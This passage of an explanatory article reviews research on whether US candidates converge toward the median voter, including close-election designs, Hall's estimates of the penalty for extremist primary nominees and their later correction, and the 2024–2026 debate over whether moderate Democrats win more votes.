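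Lee and colleagues look instead at how candidates respond when their chances of winning change. In the earlier model of policy-motivated candidates who are unsure where the median is, shifting the range of possible medians 0.1 to the left moves both candidates 0.1 to the left. In the citizen-candidate model, where nobody believes promises to compromise, the same shift changes who wins but not what either candidate would do in office.

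Comparing Democratic and Republican districts would not separate these possibilities, because their voters and candidates differ in many other ways. Lee and colleagues therefore compare House districts that Democrats barely won with districts they barely lost. Luck largely decides such close races, so the two groups of districts should be alike on average. But the winning party has a large advantage in the next election because it holds the seat. If candidates adjust their positions to their chances of winning, this advantage should change those positions.

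The study measures positions using ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal group that scores members from 0 to 100 (most liberal) on about 20 votes in each Congress. It covers 915 cases from 1946 to 1995 in which the Democrat got between 48 and 52 percent of the vote.

| Effect of a narrow Democratic win instead of a narrow Republican one | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Score of the district's representative in the Congress just elected | 47.6 points higher |
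| Democrats' chance of winning the next election | 48 percentage points higher |
| Score of the district's representative after that next election | 21.2 points higher |

If candidates never adjusted, the last figure would be the product of the first two, 47.6 × 0.48, or about 22.8. A narrow win would make the next representative more liberal only by making her more likely to be a Democrat. If candidates did adjust, the last figure would be larger, because Democrats defending a seat could be more liberal and Republicans challenging them would have to be less conservative. The actual figure is 1.6 points smaller than the product, a difference that chance can easily explain. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in each decade and with other measures of voting records, and concluded that voters "merely elect policies" instead of influencing what candidates offer.

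This is strong evidence that House members do not shift toward the centre when their seats are in danger. But the test detects only compromises that depend on a candidate's chances of winning, so the estimate would still be zero if all candidates moved the same distance toward local opinion whatever their chances. In addition, the same person represented the district in both periods in 68 percent of the cases, and a member with a public record may find it hard to change positions.

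### What keeps them apart

Policy aims, abstention, personal advantages and the threat of entry can all make candidates diverge, so divergence alone does not show which mechanism caused it. Lee and colleagues favour the explanation that candidates cannot make believable promises, and suggest that primaries may matter more than general elections. *Candidate positioning and responsiveness to constituent opinion in the U.S. House*, which uses surveys to measure opinion in each district, instead finds evidence against the positions of primary voters as an explanation. It does not rule out that candidates diverge because they care about policy or need campaign resources. Hall also cites a study that found no sign that polarization increased when American states introduced primaries.

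Some evidence from the United States and Europe supports abstention as a reason candidates don't converge. *Costly Voting in the Hotelling-Downs Model* reports that Adams, Merrill and Grofman fitted a model with abstention to surveys from five presidential elections between 1980 and 2000. In each election, the major-party candidates could gain votes by taking different positions. The same paper describes a study by Dreyer and Bauer of eleven Western European countries from 1977 to 2016. Parties there took more extreme positions as their electorates polarized, but less so where turnout was higher. In Dutch municipalities, Al Yussef found that votes were more polarized where fewer people voted, as one would expect if centrists are the most likely to stay home.

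The European results fit Downs's claim that the distribution of voters' positions matters when people can abstain. They do not test convergence between two candidates, because most of these countries have several parties and proportional representation. Both studies also measure the level of turnout, but in Wolf and Meir's model the candidates' positions depend on how strongly turnout responds to the stakes.

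In a laboratory, researchers can set the candidates' aims and the voters' positions. Aragones and Palfrey tested their model of a race between a favourite and a weaker rival this way in *The Effect of Candidate Quality on Electoral Equilibrium* (2004), with participants playing the candidates. As the model predicts, favourites chose more central positions than their rivals, and the choices changed with the amount of uncertainty about the median voter's position. The experiment shows that people respond to these incentives in a simple game with clear rewards, but politicians also answer to parties, donors and their own convictions.

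### When an extremist narrowly wins a primary

Comparing the results of moderate and extreme candidates is not enough to show whether moderation wins votes. Extremists often run in districts that are safe for their party, so they may win by large margins whatever voters think of them.

Hall's solution is to use close House primaries between 1980 and 2010. He estimates candidates' positions from their donors and keeps only primaries in which the top two were at least about a third as far apart as the parties' medians. Districts where the more extreme candidate narrowly won should be similar to those where that candidate narrowly lost, so any difference in how the party then does in the general election should come from its choice of nominee.

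The table gives the estimated effect of nominating the extremist in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Primaries used | Party's vote share | Party's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Only those where the extremist got 45 to 55 percent | −12 (6) | −53 (22) |
| All, with a curve fitted to the primary margin | −10 (3) | −37 (11) |
| A range chosen by a statistical procedure | −8 (4) | −35 (17) |

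The estimated effects are large but imprecise. The first row uses only 83 primaries, and its margin of error covers vote losses from about zero to 24 points.

The penalty can make nominating an extremist self-defeating. Suppose the Democrat stands at 0.3, and Republican primary voters can choose between a candidate at 0.7 with a 60 percent chance of winning and one at 0.9. If the second candidate's chance is 37 points lower, the average position of the winner is 0.54 with the moderate nominee and 0.44 with the extremist. Hall finds this reversal in Congress, where the district's next representative votes less like the party, on average, when it nominates the extremist than if it had nominated the moderate. The electoral penalty is still as large eight years later, partly because the other party then has the advantage of holding the seat.

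In districts safe for the party, its estimated chance of winning falls by only 8 percentage points. If the Republican's chance in the example falls from 95 to 87 percent, the average position moves right, from 0.68 to 0.82, so the extremist is the better choice for right-wing primary voters. Where neither party has an incumbent running, the estimated fall is about 49 points, so the loss of popular incumbents cannot explain the penalty.

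Hall's design compares candidates who may differ in more than their positions. If extremists are also less experienced or raise less money, the estimate includes the effect of those differences. The estimate also applies only to primaries with two serious candidates whose positions differ a good deal. Both candidates are probably on the same side of the district's median voter, so a large penalty for extremists is compatible with wide divergence between the parties.

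### The importance of district partisanship

A later study shows how easily this design can go wrong. In 2018 Hall and Daniel Thompson applied it to House elections from 2006 to 2014 and again found a large penalty. *Revising 'Who Punishes Extremist Nominees?'* (Hall and Thompson, 2025) describes a problem that Adam Bonica later pointed out to them. The extremists who narrowly won had run in districts less favorable to their party, where its share of the previous presidential vote was 6 to 12 points lower than in the districts where moderates narrowly won.

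A gap of that size can look like a penalty even if voters ignore the nominee's position. There are only a few close primaries each year, so chance had not balanced the two groups. The next table gives the estimated vote loss, in percentage points, from four versions of the calculation. The first row comes from the corrected tables in *Who Punishes Extremist Nominees?* (Hall and Thompson, 2025), which fix a separate error involving district boundaries.

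| Adjusted for | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 | 7 | 10 | 15 |
| Last presidential vote | 4 | 1 | 3 | 15 |
| Last presidential vote and election year | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Hall and Thompson now say that nobody should rely on their 2018 result. They did not find the same imbalance in elections before 2006. For 1980 to 2012, adjusting for the presidential vote gives a penalty of 4 to 5 points, about half of Hall's original estimate. The adjustment may not explain the whole difference, because the samples also differ. This one contains over 900 primaries, compared with 252 in Hall's, and may include more pairs of candidates whose positions were close together.

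The choice of ideology score matters too. The 2018 study also argued that extremists reduce their own party's share of the people who vote. In one version of the corrected estimates, that share falls by 14 points with a score based on donations, but by 3 points with a score that uses donations to predict votes in Congress. The imbalance between districts makes both figures doubtful as estimates of the true effect, but they show how much the result can depend on the score.

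### How far the advantage has shrunk

Most studies covering several decades find that moderation helps candidates less than it used to. Utych's *Man bites blue dog* concluded that moderates' advantage in congressional elections had disappeared. Good Authority's *Do moderate candidates really do better in elections?* (2025) reviews later work with more mixed results. Brandice Canes-Wrone and Michael Kistner found that the advantage in House elections declined from 1980 to 2016, and that by 2010 to 2016 it was too small to distinguish from zero. But it declined only for challengers, while incumbents, whose positions voters know more about, benefited from moderation throughout.

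The 2022 version of the study by Handan-Nader and colleagues found that moderates' advantage in state legislative elections had shrunk to nearly zero in a decade. The published version uses new ideology scores and, according to Good Authority, finds a milder decline, with the advantage in 2020 half of what it was in 2000.

Another approach compares candidates for different offices on the same ballot. If a moderate candidate for governor gets more votes in a precinct than a progressive Senate candidate from the same party, the precinct's partisanship cannot explain the difference. *The Electoral Consequences of Ideological Persuasion* (Bonica, Rhee and Studen, 2025) applies this method to elections from 2016 to 2022. According to Noahpinion's *Moderation is good for its own sake*, it finds a smaller benefit from moderation than some election analysts do. A study summarized in National Affairs'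 *Changing Parties* makes similar comparisons but infers ideology from the language of candidates' websites and social media. It finds that moderates do better, especially in competitive races and elections for governor.

In *2026 Election Recap I*, Caley and Wertheimer (2026) combine the two ideas. They trained language models to classify candidates by the party faction their websites and advertisements most resembled, then compared candidates within precincts, adjusting for incumbency and fundraising. They published 51 predictions on the day of the November 2026 midterm elections. Ten days later they could check 46 of them, and 35 were right. Coin tosses would have averaged 23.

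Some of the apparent disagreement between studies comes from their units. Caley and Wertheimer measure margins, so a candidate who wins 75 to 25 scores 2 points higher than one who wins 74 to 26, although her vote share is only 1 point higher. The table converts their figures to vote shares.

| Elections | Candidates compared | Moderate's advantage in vote share |
|---|---|---|
| State legislatures, 2000–2022 | The two leading candidates in a close primary | 2 to 5 points |
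| State legislatures, 2000–2022 | One standard deviation apart | 1.6 points |
| All levels, 2020–2024 | About three standard deviations apart | 2 to 2.5 points |
| All levels, 2026 | About three standard deviations apart | Slightly over 1 point |

These rows use different scores, so a standard deviation doesn't mean exactly the same thing in each. But the recent estimates are all far below Hall's original 8 to 12 points. An advantage of 1 or 2 points can decide a close race but doesn't matter in most others.

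### The dispute over 2024 and 2026

These numbers have become part of a debate among Democrats about whom to nominate. In October 2025, a *New York Times* editorial used endorsements by political committees to identify moderates and concluded that they had clearly outperformed other candidates for Congress in 2024. Morris (2025), in *The New York Times is wrong about the electoral value of moderation*, puts the claimed advantage at about 4 points. According to The Argument, Morris and Bonica objected that the editorial ignored incumbency and fundraising. Many of the moderates were well-funded incumbents, who tend to do better than their party's presidential candidate anyway. Bonica's *The New York Times’ “Moderation Advantage” Is a Statistical Illusion* adds that the comparison group mixed well-funded progressives with candidates who had no money and no chance of winning.

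The objection is sound, but adjusting for these factors can also remove part of the effect of moderation. If a candidate attracts donors or first won her seat because she is moderate, the votes she gains from money and incumbency are partly a result of moderation. The estimated effect is likely to be too high without the adjustment and may be too low with it.

Analysts who adjust for the circumstances of each race still disagree about whether moderates had an advantage in 2024. Split Ticket's *Are Moderates More Electable?* (2025) sorts members of Congress by caucus and calls the moderates' advantage "crystal clear", though it acknowledges that the correlation does not establish a cause. According to Split Ticket's figures for Democratic incumbents, quoted in Third Way's *Debunking Myths About the Democratic Party*, members of the Blue Dogs, the most conservative Democratic caucus, did 3.6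 points better than expected, members of the larger New Democrat caucus did 0.5 points better, and incumbents endorsed by two left-wing groups did 5 points worse. By contrast, Strength In Numbers, Morris's newsletter, finds that the advantage has declined markedly over 25 years and was not substantial in 2024. It warns that picking out members already known as moderates exaggerates the benefit of moderate positions.

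Caucus labels and endorsements may capture more than ideology. Split Ticket notes that the Blue Dogs' political committee consistently endorses the candidates who go on to do best, which could mean it is good at recognizing strong candidates. The New Democrats' small advantage suggests that much of the gap lies at the two ends of the party.

Democrats won both the House and the Senate in the 2026 midterms with very different kinds of candidates, and both wings of the party claimed the result as support for their approach (Cameron 2026, *Democrats are divided over what midterm victory means*). *Moderates Made Democratic Majorities*, by the centre-left advocacy group Third Way, reports that seven moderate Senate candidates in states Donald Trump had won ran on average 5 points ahead of their party's House candidates in the same state. Three candidates further to the left, in Michigan, Minnesota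 and Maine, ran on average 5 points behind. Comparing candidates within a state is a reasonable way to allow for its partisanship, but three candidates are very few, and most of their average deficit comes from Maine, where the candidate ran 10 points behind. The other two ran only 2 and 3 points behind.

*Did Moderate Democrats Really Outperform the Left?* (2026), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, criticizes another common comparison, which assumes that a typical Democrat would gain the same number of points everywhere. It suggests assuming instead that she would win over the same fraction of the people who had not voted Democratic last time. This choice can reverse which candidate appears to have done better. Suppose Kamala Harris, the Democratic presidential candidate in 2024, got 55 percent in one state and 42 in another, and the average gain in 2026 is 7.5 points. The first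 assumption predicts a gain of 7.5 points in both states, while the second predicts a larger gain in the state where Harris got 42 percent, because more people there had not voted Democratic.

| | Harris 55% | Harris 42% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected result, equal gain in points | 62.5% | 49.5% |
| Expected result, equal fraction won over | 61.6% | 50.4% |
| Actual result | 62% | 50% |

On the first assumption, the candidate in the more Democratic state did worse than expected and the other did better. On the second, the reverse is true. The usual method favours moderates because left-wing Democrats tend to run in more Democratic places. Jacobin concludes that moderates have a tiny advantage at best.

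Caley and Wertheimer avoid this problem by comparing candidates in the same precinct and year. They find that moderates still had an advantage in 2026, but that it was almost 50% smaller than in 2020 to 2024. One unusually good year for Democrats isn't enough to tell whether the decline will last.

If a progressive Senate candidate brings new voters to the polls, they can also vote for every other Democrat on the ballot, so a same-precinct comparison between candidates will miss much of her contribution. A study by Austin Cutler, Hans Hassell and Kevin Reuning, described in Good Authority, used surveys of more than 250,000 people from 2010 to 2022. Voters were more likely to turn out and support their own party's House candidate when they saw that candidate as more extreme. They were also more likely to turn out against an opponent they saw as extreme, but this effect was smaller.

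Downs expected voters on a party's flank to behave this way, though enthusiastic supporters may also be quicker to describe their candidate as strongly liberal or conservative. If the effect is real, the value of moderation depends on the district. An extreme Republican would see a net gain in votes where Republicans are numerous and a net loss where Democrats are.
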